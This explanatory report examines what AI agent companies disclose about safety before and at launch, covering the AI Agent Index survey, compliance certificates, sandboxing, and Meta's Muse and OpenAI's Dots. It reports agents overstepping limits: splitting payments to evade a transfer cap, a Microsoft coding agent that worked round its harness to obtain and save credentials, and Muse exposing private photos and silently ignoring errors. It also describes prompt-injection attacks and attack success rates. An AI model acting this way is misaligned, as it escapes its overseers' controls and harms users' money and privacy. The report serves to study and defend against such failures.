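# What AI agent companies disclose before launch, and whether it makes agents safer

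## Agent products and what their makers can disclose

An agent product is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, with limited human involvement. Where a chatbot can explain an overdue bill, an agent product can find the bill in the user's mailbox and pay it. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, sell some of these products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. Many other sellers are startups and enterprise software vendors, which usually build on a model from one of those labs. These agent product companies are the main subject here.

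A business that buys an agent product cannot see most of what determines how the product behaves. It knows what the makers publish and whatever a contract requires them to hand over. So it matters what the makers disclose and which parts of the product they can describe.

### Model, harness and deployment

Suppose a startup sells a wholesaler an agent that reads the wholesaler's mail and pays its suppliers' invoices. Three layers determine what the agent does. The model is the trained network, which on its own only produces text. The harness is the code around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions. The deployment is the wholesaler's set-up, which consists of the mailbox and bank account it has connected, the spending limit, and the employee who signs off. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) treats tools as a separate component between harness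 and environment, but three layers are enough to show who controls what.

When an invoice arrives, the harness gives the model the email, the startup's instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a request, perhaps to look up the matching purchase order. The harness checks the request against the permissions, runs it and gives the model the result. This repeats until the model requests a payment. The harness then sends the money, holds the payment for a person to approve, or blocks it.

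The lab trains the model and decides when to update or retire it. The startup writes the harness. The wholesaler connects the accounts and sets the limits, within the options the startup offers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty agents, describes how real products divide control in different ways. OpenAI controls both the model and the harness in ChatGPT Agent and can see the context in which it runs. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, runs its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and lets business customers configure them from templates. The survey calls the deployed result a "joint product" of platform and customer, and neither fully sees what the other contributed.

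*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act similarly distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system and the deployer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that the model's provider and the agent's provider may be separate legal entities with separate obligations. Knowledge is also divided among the parties. Users know best what they will do with the software, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that they may not know about failures that someone further up the supply chain has already found.

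No single company can write a complete safety report on the wholesaler's invoice agent. The lab can report its own test results for the model, and the startup can report on the default configuration, but only the wholesaler knows that someone in accounts raised the payment limit last month to clear a backlog.

### What tests of the model leave open

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "scaffold-generalization" (a scaffold is roughly a harness) for the assumption that a bare model's answers predict what an agent built on it will do. Applying the lab's results to the invoice agent relies on this assumption, and there are four reasons to doubt it.

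In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) built a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting payments to get round the limit. In one example, a model without tools refused to move $2,000. Given the same prompt and a transfer tool, it proposed two payments of $1,000 and made both. In the worst condition, which used vaguely worded requests, Llama 3.1 broke or tried to break the rules in 85% of runs. Both models in the study were old by 2026, and a model with no transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so part of the contrast comes from the study's design. Even so, a correct refusal in text is weak evidence of how a model will act when it has a payment tool.

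Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads and the agent follows it as if its user had written it. Anyone can email the wholesaler, so a fraudster might send an invoice with a line saying that the supplier has changed banks and telling the agent to update the record before paying. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make an agent do what the attacker wants.

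That rate depends heavily on the harness. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in three openly available harnesses, in 14 combinations, on 128 cases that each paired an ordinary task with a planted instruction. Attack success ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%. Attacks on one model, GLM-5.2, succeeded 54.7% of the time in the OpenClaw harness and 12.6% in Nanobot. It completed more than 90% of its legitimate tasks in both, so the lower rate in Nanobot didn't come from refusing to work. The ranking of models also changed with the harness. Of the four models that ran in all three, GLM-5.2 was the safest in Nanobot but third in OpenClaw. An AI judge scored the runs, and on a sample it agreed with fixed checks of attack success about 90% of the time. That leaves some noise, but not nearly enough to produce the fourfold gap between GLM-5.2's two rates.

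The model also matters. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, two models with identical task skill in the same harness differed by 39.3 percentage points in attack success. *HarnessSafe* (2026), which covers seven harnesses, concludes that neither the model's name nor the harness's name is enough to predict how well an agent contains an attack. Tests therefore have to cover the combination of model and harness.

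An agent's memory can lead it to act unsafely even without an attacker. Many agents write notes to themselves between sessions. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell an agent during trivial coding chores, such as deleting a stale to-do file, that it need not keep asking for confirmation. The agent recorded this as a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a fresh session with a simulated high-stakes task, in which the agent should have checked first. Two Claude models skipped the check in under 1% of runs without the note and in 35% to 81% with it, depending on the model and the type of task. In the paper's illustration, the agent sends a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

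This result is a particular problem for launch documents. A company could test its invoice agent in clean sessions and honestly publish a failure rate near zero, but the agent would behave differently by the following week for a customer who had once told it to stop asking.

The last of the four is permissions, which the customer mostly controls. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical case similar to the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. The weakness is in what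 the organisation connected to the agent and allowed it to do, which no test of the model would cover.

### How much the user still decides

Permissions also determine how often a person has input. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. The right-hand column applies them to the invoice agent.

| Level | User's role | What happens with an invoice |
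|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk does the work and asks the agent to read out a total or find an order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Clerk and agent share the pile, and the clerk can take over any item |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the process and asks the clerk for preferences, such as whom to pay first |
| 4 | Approver | The agent comes to the clerk only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off |
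| 5 | Observer | The agent pays; the clerk can read the log and switch it off |

Feng and his co-authors treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can put a very capable model in a harness that asks the user about every action, or let a weak model run unattended. They also warn that approval at level 4 can become rubber-stamping, with the clerk clicking "approve" forty times a morning without reading. A company can therefore say truthfully that a human approves every payment even when the buyer has little protection.

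One product can operate at several levels of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but that agents triggered by data changes can run in the background without approval. Anyone describing a product's autonomy therefore needs to specify the configuration.

### Safeguards, and the documents that describe them

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can read, change or contact. Anthropic splits the risk of its own agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and a sandbox limits the damage. It suits an agent that writes code better than one that pays bills, because the bill-paying agent needs a tool that sends money outside the sandbox, and that tool can also send fraudulent payments. For that agent, a spending cap and a fixed list of payees probably do more to limit the damage.

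In a staged rollout, an agent is released to successively larger groups, with a decision between stages to continue, change or stop. Each stage can also expand what the agent is allowed to do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend starting with little access and autonomy and adding more as evaluation supports it. For example, the wholesaler might let the agent draft payments for a month before letting it send any.

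An incident is an event in which an agent caused harm or broke a limit it was meant to respect, whether or not an attacker was involved. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes outside the permitted window and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved that, and the agent could not undo it.

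Companies describe their safeguards in several kinds of document, which are easy to confuse. A system card is a developer's published report on a model or product's tests, risks and safeguards. For the reasons above, a card for the model gives much less information about the invoice agent than a card for the agent itself would. Third-party testing is safety or security testing by an organisation other than the developer. A compliance certificate is an auditor's statement that a company's controls meet a general standard such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001. Such a certificate can be sound without showing whether the agent will pay a forged invoice. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It often runs alongside coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or a deadline.

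### When companies disclose, and to whom

Before launch, a company can say what it plans to test, who has early access and what result would make it delay the launch. Outsiders can still object at that point, though nobody yet knows how the product behaves in ordinary use. At launch, the company can publish test results and describe the product's safeguards. After launch, it can report incidents, fixes and changes to the product.

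Launch documents also become outdated. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that developers can remove parts as models improve. A startup may replace the model in its product, or add a tool, without changing the product's name. Feng and colleagues account for such changes in their proposal for "autonomy certificates". A developer would give an outside body a working agent and a written case that it stays at or below a given level of autonomy. The body would run private tests and issue a certificate, which a change of tools or environment could invalidate.

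The audience matters as much as the date. Public statements let buyers compare products and researchers check claims. Customers under contract may receive more, such as an auditor's full report or security test results, which they must usually keep confidential. Regulators may receive information that neither the public nor customers see. Studies of public documents alone will therefore undercount what companies disclose. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge this, and they record "none found" separately from a confirmed "none" in their survey.

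### What was said, whether it was true, and whether it changed anything

Suppose the startup's launch page promises that no payment above $500 goes out without human approval. Three questions about that promise need quite different evidence.

Anyone can check what a company said by reading its public statements. Surveys of documents cover only what companies said. The AI Agent Index, for example, recorded public statements and ran no tests of its own.

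Somebody has to run the product to learn whether the promise is true. They might try a payment of $501, then two of $400 to the same supplier, then the first one again after telling the agent to stop asking. Outsiders can rarely check the promise from the published material. HubSpot names a firm that did penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break in) on Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found neither methods nor results. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that companies test their own systems for prompt injection with their own methods and that nobody independently verifies the results. This criticism also applies to Anthropic, which sells agents itself.

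It is much harder to establish whether the promise changed anyone's conduct. The startup may have built the approval step because it would have to describe it in public, because its first customer insisted, or because its engineers thought it obvious. Distinguishing these explanations requires a comparison, such as between the same companies before and after a duty to disclose, or between similar companies with and without one. The economic theory of unraveling predicts that nearly every seller will disclose, because buyers treat silence as bad news. But it doesn't predict that products will improve, since a seller can disclose that a product is poor without improving it. Finding that companies with longer safety documents have safer agents would not help much either. If careful companies also disclose more, that pattern would appear even where the documents had changed nothing.

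## Surveys of what agent companies publish

The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of thirty agents by Staufer and colleagues, is the fullest record of what agent companies say in public. It covers public information available up to 31 December 2025. The team released the paper in February 2026 and revised it in May, changing some of the numbers. For example, the number of blank entries rose from 198 to 227 out of 1,350. The University of Cambridge's February press statement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, has the older figures, including a ranking of product types that the revision reversed.

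### Thirty products, 45 entries each

The researchers began with 95 candidates, which they found mainly by asking chatbots with web search for significant agents. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, a product had to be able to plan, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things in its environment and handle a range of related tasks. It also had to be prominent, meaning that it had drawn enough public interest (10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub) or that its developer was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments. Finally, it had to be general-purpose and available for the public to use off the shelf.

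Thirty products met the selection criteria: 12 chat assistants with tools, five browser agents, and 13 enterprise platforms on which businesses build or run agents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make 10 of the products, including seven of the chat assistants.

Seven of the authors filled in 45 entries for each product from documentation, websites, demonstrations, papers and legal terms. Each author filled in particular entries for all thirty products, and at least one other author checked them. They also opened accounts to look at the products where they could. In December 2025 they sent each company its draft and allowed four weeks, including Christmas and New Year, for corrections. About 23% of companies replied in some form, but they received substantive comments on only four of the thirty agents.

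Two of the team's rules affect the results. The team generally did not count tests of a model on its own as tests of the agent. It also judged a platform by the most capable agent a customer could readily build on it, which is a demanding standard for a vendor whose customers mostly build simple agents.

### Where the blanks are

Eight of the 45 entries for each product concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the types of risk evaluated, internal safety results, third-party testing, benchmark scores, bug bounties or disclosure programmes, and known incidents. Across the thirty products, 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%) are blank, compared with 92 of the other 1,110 (8%). The comparison is a little unfair because the other entries include basic facts that companies can hardly avoid publishing, such as the product's name and website.

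A blank under "known incidents" is also ambiguous, because it may mean that nothing has gone wrong. Staufer and colleagues found incidents or reported security concerns for eight agents, which leaves 22. Without that field, at least 113 of the remaining 210 entries are blank, so more than half of the safety information is missing either way.

Enterprise agents have the highest share of blank entries, at 69 of 104 (66%), followed by browser agents at 24 of 40 (60%) and chat agents at 42 of 96 (44%). In the February version, browser agents had the highest share, at 64% against 63% for enterprise agents. There are only five browser agents, so one entry changes their figure by 2.5 percentage points, and their ranking against enterprise agents doesn't mean much.

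The lower figure for chat agents probably has more to do with who makes them than with the chat format. Anthropic's Claude Code is the only product with information under all eight headings, while two other chat agents, Manus and Moonshot's Kimi agent, have information under just one.

The table shows how many of the thirty agents had each kind of public information.

| Public information | Agents |
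|---|---|
| Compliance with at least one general standard, such as SOC 2 | 25 |
| Bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure programme | 18 |
| Reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| Sandboxing or a virtual machine | 9 |
| Capability benchmark results | 9 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |
| System card specific to the agent | 4 |
| Third-party testing | 3 |

The other 25 agents had no public internal safety results. Staufer and colleagues found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents and counted it as documented for three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The paper doesn't explain the status of the other four. HubSpot's Breeze is probably one of them, since HubSpot names a testing firm but doesn't give results.

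Every entry in the last two rows of the table is from a frontier lab. None of the twenty products from other companies had its own system card or third-party testing that the team counted as documented. Some of the twenty come from Chinese companies that train their own models, but most come from startups and enterprise vendors that build on other companies' models.

The count of four system cards is uncertain. Staufer and colleagues twice list cards for ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, but in their case study of ChatGPT Agent they say that only it and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card. The sample entry for Claude Code may explain the difference, because it cites a section on agentic misuse in the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5, which a strict count would exclude. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use does not appear under that name among the thirty products.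 The count of safety frameworks is also inconsistent. In the text of the *2025 AI Agent Index*, one of the five Chinese agents has a framework, but in a chart the figure is 40%, which would be two.

Whether the right number is two or four, very few companies publish a safety report on the agent they sell. Such reports are also scarce for the products that act most independently. The AI Agent Index classifies 13 agents as having frontier levels of autonomy, and lists four of them with any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

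### What a compliance certificate covers

Agent companies document compliance standards, usually SOC 2 and ISO 27001, much more often than they publish safety results. Twenty of the 21 agents from American companies had at least one documented standard, as did one of the five from Chinese companies and all four from companies in other countries.

In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm checks a company's controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security, including how it identifies risks, assigns responsibility, chooses controls and reviews them. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, applies the same approach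 to managing AI.

For the startup with the invoice agent, an auditor might check who can open the customer database, whether former employees can still log in, and whether a second engineer reviews code changes. These checks are useful because the agent reads the wholesaler's mail, and a thief who gets into the startup's database could steal that mail without prompt injection. The auditor is also an outsider who has seen evidence that the public has not.

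But these checks don't test how the agent behaves. Even ISO/IEC 42001, the most relevant of the three, certifies how a company manages its AI work and doesn't set a maximum attack success rate for a product. For this reason, Staufer and colleagues exclude general compliance audits when they count third-party testing.

### HubSpot Breeze as an enterprise case

HubSpot's Breeze is the index's case study of how enterprise vendors disclose information. It is one of four products in the index that run autonomously without a documented way to stop them.

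HubSpot does describe some safeguards. User roles and tool permissions limit what an agent can do, and PurpleLlama, a set of open tools, gives the model some protection. Breeze mostly works on HubSpot's own databases and a customer's internal tools, which Staufer and colleagues regard as a natural sandbox. They also list SOC 2, GDPR and HIPAA as HubSpot's compliance certifications. GDPR and HIPAA are laws, on European data protection and American health records, so a buyer is relying on HubSpot's statement that it complies with them.

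HubSpot's trust centre, the part of its website for security-minded customers, has the same emphasis. Its *Content Generation* page lists two controls for each of four Breeze agents: the model's supplier does not retain the data, and no third party trains its models on customer data. The page lists the same controls for the Prospecting Agent, which contacts potential customers, as for an agent that writes social media posts. HubSpot links both controls to an entry in a well-known list of ten security risks for language-model software, but not to the first entry, prompt injection. In a May 2026 copy of the page, the Content Agent still had the placeholder text "Description of the new feature".

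Both promises matter to a customer with confidential records. Neither is about what the agent will do with its permissions.

Elsewhere on its site, HubSpot says that its systems are "independently audited" and directs readers to model cards on its AI features. A firm called PacketLabs did the penetration test, and Staufer and colleagues say that HubSpot provides no results from it. However, *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, by the security company Adversa AI, reports that PacketLabs found low overall risk and that HubSpot had not fully fixed prompt injection. Adversa AI's source for the second finding is the index's online entry on Breeze.

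If Adversa AI is right, at least a summary of the result was public, and the paper is too absolute on this point. But Adversa AI's profile isn't very careful. It gives Breeze an overall risk score of 4.01 in one place and 2.93 in another. Either way, "not fully fixed" is of little use to a buyer, who would need to know which attacks still worked, against which agent, and what the attacker could make it do.

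The review site G2 has published evidence of how an agent behaved, which compliance certificates don't show. In G2's *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent*, HubSpot's support agent passed an average of 18.5 out of 50 tasks and scored 69% for policy compliance. These scores measure support work, so they are a poor guide to security.

Other enterprise vendors describe their safeguards in similarly general terms. Salesforce's *How we build trusted AI* describes stress tests, hackathons and bug bounties, and lists several types of guardrail, including one that detects and blocks prompt injection. The description doesn't give the share of attacks this guardrail catches, which could be half or nearly all.

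### The charge of safety-washing

Staufer and colleagues call this pattern a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level safety and ethics frameworks but only selected parts of the evidence outsiders would need to assess the risk. In the University of Cambridge statement, Staufer adds that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by writing about the underlying model while saying little about the agent built on it.

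The numbers partly support the charge. Companies refer to a safety framework for fifteen agents but publish internal safety results for only five. A document about the model is also a poor substitute for one about the product, because the harness changes an agent's behaviour so much.

The other half of their argument, that companies are much more open about capability than about safety, is weaker than it sounds. It holds for descriptions, since nearly every company explains at length what its agent can do. It is less clear for measurements. Companies have published capability benchmarks for nine agents and safety results for five. Most of these companies publish few measurements of any kind, which looks more like ordinary software marketing than an effort to hide bad safety results in particular.

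"Washing" also suggests an intention to mislead, which public documents can't establish. Some enterprise vendors may just be publishing what their customers request. Corporate purchasing departments routinely ask for SOC 2 reports, and if few ask for attack success rates, vendors have little commercial reason to produce them. Platform vendors can also fairly object that they don't know what their customers will build. That objection is weaker for ready-made templates, which vendors could test in their default settings.

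### Comparing 2025 with 2024

An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), documented 67 systems as of 31 December 2024, with 33 entries for each. Thirteen systems (19.4%) had a public safety policy, five (7.5%) had public internal safety evaluations, and six (9%) had public external ones. Most of the systems with formal, publicly reported testing came from a few large companies. Developers were much more open about how their systems worked, with documentation available for 47 systems (70.1%) and code for 33 (49.3%).

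The two editions are not directly comparable, because they cover different populations and the differences affect the shares being compared. In the earlier edition, 19% had a safety policy or framework, 7.5% had internal safety results, and 9% had external testing. In the later edition, the shares were 50%, 17%, and 10%.

The 2024 edition included 18 academic projects, and university groups rarely write corporate safety policies. But even if all 13 policies belonged to the 49 company systems, 27% of those systems would have one, so excluding the academic projects explains only part of the difference from 2025.

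The new entry rules probably explain more of it. In 2025 a product could count as prominent because its developer had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised to publish safety frameworks, the kind of document the researchers then counted. The $1 billion threshold also favours companies that can afford a policy department.

The questions also changed. The AI Agent Index reports that its team kept only nine unaltered, added 16 new ones, derived another 16 from old ones by modifying, splitting or merging them, and deleted eight. The idea of what counts as an agent changed too. Casper and colleagues left out IBM's watsonx because they considered it not meaningfully more agentic than an ordinary chatbot, but a year later the index included watsonx Orchestrate.

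Showing a trend would require coding the same products by the same rules in both years. Even then, a one-year improvement might not last. On a separate index for companies that train models, the average score rose from 37 to 58 and then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Casper and colleagues decided not to score developers, partly because they worried that companies might respond to a scorecard with perfunctory, selective disclosure. A later rise in the number of filled entries could therefore mean that companies had learned what the researchers look for.

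### How much to read into a blank

A "none found" entry doesn't show that a company does nothing, since a vendor might test its agent against prompt injection every week and never mention it. The correction period makes it somewhat more likely that the blanks are accurate, because each company could see its own and correct them by replying with a link. But most companies didn't reply, and not answering an email over the holidays is weak evidence that they had nothing to send.

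Private disclosure to customers makes this worse, especially for enterprise products. Enterprise vendors can share documents privately with their customers, but someone paying $20 a month for a chat assistant sees only what is public. Public documents therefore probably miss the most for enterprise agents, which also have the most blanks. The 22-point gap between enterprise and chat agents may overstate the difference in what their buyers know, but it doesn't overstate the difference in what researchers, journalists and the rest of the public know, since they can't see the private documents.

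The selection rules leave out much of the market. The 95 candidates included well-known agent products such as Cursor, Devin, Replit Agent, Harvey and Sierra, but none of these is among the final thirty. The startup with the invoice agent would be excluded as both too small and too specialised. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that smaller companies may disclose differently. Without data, it isn't clear whether they disclose more or less. A small company has fewer people to write safety documents, but one that sells only to banks may face harder questions than the maker of a general-purpose assistant does.

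The index is also a year-end snapshot, and products change quickly. Staufer and colleagues report that Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models, but Adversa AI also lists a Claude model. In June 2026, the AI Agent Index website still presented the 2025 edition as current, so it lacked anything companies had published in the first half of 2026.

The date matters even more for what companies disclose before or at launch, because a document that was online on 31 December 2025 may have appeared long after the product did. For example, Anthropic first released Claude Code, the best-documented product of the thirty, in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. The safety evaluation in its index entry comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released that November.

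## What launch documents say about sandboxing

At the end of 2025, companies had publicly documented a sandbox or virtual machine for nine of the thirty products in the AI Agent Index. That count doesn't show how informative the documents are. A buyer learns almost nothing from "Our agent runs in a secure sandbox", because every sandbox for a useful agent has openings. The invoice agent has to read mail and send money, so its buyer needs to know what can pass through those openings and what blocks everything else.

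### What a containment statement needs to specify

Seven items cover most of what a buyer needs. The right-hand column shows how the startup with the invoice agent might fill them in.

| Item | What the buyer needs to know | Possible entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation boundary | What separates the agent from other customers and from the vendor's own systems | Each customer's agent runs on its own virtual machine |
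| Network access | Which outside services the agent can reach | The mail server and the bank's payment service, and nothing else |
| Credentials | Where passwords and keys sit, and whether the agent can read them | A separate service holds the bank key |
| Approvals | Which actions need a person's consent, and what enforces that | The payment service holds any payment above $500 |
| Defaults | What applies if the customer changes no settings | The agent drafts payments but cannot send them |
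| Known gaps | What the safeguards do not stop | A forged invoice for $400 from a listed supplier would go through |
| Test results | How often the safeguards failed, in what configuration | 9 of 400 planted instructions led to a wrong payment |

The approvals entry has to name what enforces a rule because the rule's strength depends on it. If the $500 limit is a line in the model's instructions, an instruction planted in an invoice might cause the model to ignore it, but the planted instruction has no effect on the limit if the payment service applies it.

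An agent can also bypass its harness when nobody is attacking it. Microsoft described such a case in August 2026, in an account of how one of its teams built containment for a coding agent. The harness was supposed to fetch the agent's credentials and determine its authority. When the agent's login expired during an early test, it worked out the login procedure from its own source code, got a researcher to complete it, and saved the new credentials for reuse. The team counts this among the failures that led it to move enforcement out of the agent.

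Where credentials are kept matters for a similar reason. Anthropic points out that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't be stolen from it, whether the cause is a careless user, an attacker or a model that finds a "creative" path. This is stronger protection than training the model to keep secrets, because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

Known gaps are the detail vendors are most likely to leave out. Every honest statement would list some, because parts of the problem remain unsolved. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes shared practices for models, guardrails, harnesses and tools, and ends with a list of open technical challenges.

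### Meta's launch-day account of Muse

Meta released Muse, a personal agent for consumers, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta trains its own models, so it is not an agent product company in the sense used here. But on launch day it published *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a long technical account of containment that is detailed enough to check against the list.

Sheasha, a vice president at Meta's AI division, assumes that the agent may be under attack and that the system should limit the damage. For example, a user might ask Muse to answer a plumber's email and pay the deposit.

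In its data centres, Meta runs a separate virtual machine (a software version of a complete computer) for each user, and the user's phone connects to it. The virtual machine stores the user's files, data and credentials, and has a browser and enough computing power to compile code. Muse has to send some data out of the virtual machine for inference (running the model) and telemetry (reports on how the system is working).

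The harness and the tools it runs sit behind a second barrier inside the virtual machine: a container, which is an isolated area with its own file system and a restricted network connection. Software in a container still shares the core of the operating system with software outside it, so Meta also blocks some of the requests that the container can make to that core. An agent with full administrator rights inside the container has only an ordinary user's rights outside it. Sheasha describes the result as two security domains on one machine. The domain that reads the plumber's email, and anything an attacker has planted in it, is kept away from the more sensitive data.

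Meta runs its safety services and keeps credentials outside the container. One of the services uses separate models and classifiers to inspect what goes to and from the main model, partly to catch prompt injection. Meta (2026) promises in its launch announcement that Muse can use passwords without seeing them, including those that a user types into the browser. For the deposit, a payment service can generate a single-use card number, so the plumber's website never gets the real one.

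Finally, the Sentinel, a separate agent on the same virtual machine, must approve the reply and the payment. According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet without this approval. The Sentinel compares each outgoing request with existing policies, which record what the user or the system has already permitted. If no policy fits, SiliconANGLE reports, the Sentinel asks the user. The question doesn't pass through the model, so an attacker who controls the model can't reword "Pay $4,000 to a new account?" as something harmless.

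This last barrier matters a great deal for an agent like Muse. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" limits agents that might encounter prompt injection to at most two of three properties in a session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises them. The properties are handling untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Muse has all three as soon as it reads and answers a user's mail, so by Meta's own rule its safety depends on the approvals and the Sentinel, even if the virtual machine never leaks.

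### What the Muse account leaves unmeasured

Meta's account covers the first four items in the list well: the isolation boundary, the control on network traffic, where credentials are kept and what enforces approvals. It also gives some defaults. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and users choose whether it can only read their mail or also send it. Meta trains its models on users' interactions unless the users opt out.

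The policies are harder to assess. If a user tells Muse to stop asking about emails to the plumber, the policy might cover one message, one address or all outgoing mail. Under a broad policy, Muse could send a harmful message without asking the user. A buyer would need to know how broad these permissions are and when they expire.

Meta's launch announcement does not give the share of planted instructions that the classifiers miss, the share of harmful requests that the Sentinel lets through, or how often users approve something they should have refused. Readers can't work out these failure rates from any description of the architecture either.

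Sheasha writes that Meta employees used Muse from early 2026, testers attacked it, and outside researchers searched for flaws in a private bug bounty. A buyer can learn from this that Meta tried to find weaknesses, but not how Muse performed.

On launch day Meta also opened the bounty to everyone, with a top reward of $300,000 and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Few companies would offer $130,000 for an attack they expected to succeed often, so the offer suggests some confidence. It could also just mean that Meta can afford the payouts. An outside researcher soon used the programme to report a flaw that could have exposed a user's virtual machine, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026).

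The HarnessRisk tests provide the kind of number that is missing, but for other harnesses, including OpenClaw, which Muse is modelled on. Those results don't carry over to Muse, because it has a different model and more safeguards. Meta could run the same sort of test on Muse in its default settings and publish the result.

### What employees reported in launch week

Meta's employees were less reassuring in internal posts about testing Muse, which Reuters reporter Katie Paul described. Some of the posts were written in the week of the launch. One tester wrote that Muse was so useful for travel arrangements that it became "the third participant" on a honeymoon. Others reported serious security flaws. In one case, a user asked about the toys visible in pictures from a child's birthday party, and the agent bypassed its guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos.

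The virtual machine and the container could both have worked perfectly in that case. Isolation keeps an agent away from other people's data, but the photos belonged to someone whose account the agent could already access. As the post describes it, the failure was in the controls on what the agent may do with its access, which are also the hardest part of the design to judge from a diagram.

Another employee had asked Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and silently ignored other errors. This is more a reliability problem than a containment problem, though both matter to a user who relies on an agent to report what it has done.

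The posts are limited evidence. They don't show how many employees tested Muse without trouble, and a reporter is more likely to hear about failures than about tests that went well. Meta may also have fixed some of the flaws before outsiders got access. The company didn't answer Paul's questions about the specific incidents. Still, the posts include examples of the safeguards failing, which the launch announcement does not. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reported more such posts in November.

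Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Paul that Meta had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure, and that the extra work allowed it to "hit the minimum bar". So Meta apparently had a standard for release and had judged that an earlier version didn't meet it. Shah's quoted remarks don't define that standard. If Meta had published it, outsiders could have asked whether the standard should allow a product that exposes photos in its launch week.

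Staff access is another gap. Meta's policies bar it from looking inside users' virtual machines, but David Singleton, another Meta vice president, told *Wired* that it would be technically possible, as SiliconANGLE reported. The launch announcement also implied that Meta could get into the version it was launching, because it promised a later version, Muse Confidential VM, encrypted with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". Meta presented the fix as a coming feature, but a containment statement should list the current access as a gap.

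### Why a description is not evidence that the boundary holds

The best evidence on this point also comes from Muse. Citing internal posts, security documents and an anonymous source at Meta, *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that engineers found several flaws in the weeks before the launch that could let an agent break out of its virtual machine. According to the source, at least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive internal databases. The matter reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and security teams worked nights and weekends on fixes.

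Meta executives wrote in an internal post on 18 September that this hardening work began on 27 August and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". The work reduced what the agents could reach and restricted where they could connect. Muse launched less than two weeks after the work began, so some of the hardening probably happened after Sheasha published the account of the design.

The statement "each user's agent runs in an isolated virtual machine" described the design equally well before and after those fixes. The fixes changed the chance that an attacker could get out, but nobody outside Meta could tell that from the description.

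Companies test products before launch to find flaws like these, and Koebler notes that a security push of this type is not necessarily unusual. The anonymous source made a more serious charge, that Meta rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid a delay. This is one person's judgement, and Meta's spokesperson defended its safety work. Published test results would have helped outsiders decide between the two accounts. Meta could have reported how long outside testers spent trying to escape the sandbox, how many ways out they found, and how many it had closed by launch day.

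A design description still has some value. It rules out some failures if it is true, and it gives researchers specific claims to test. If Meta promises that Muse never sees a password, researchers can refute that by finding one password in Muse's memory, but they have no way to refute a statement like "we take security seriously".

### OpenAI's account of Dots

OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on personal agents, on 29 September 2026, three weeks after Muse. The same day, it published a containment account, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), which covers much the same ground as Meta's. Each dot has its own computer and a protected workspace, users can set custom rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. OpenAI also presents access permissions and action approvals in its product announcement, *Introducing dots*, under the heading "You're always in control".

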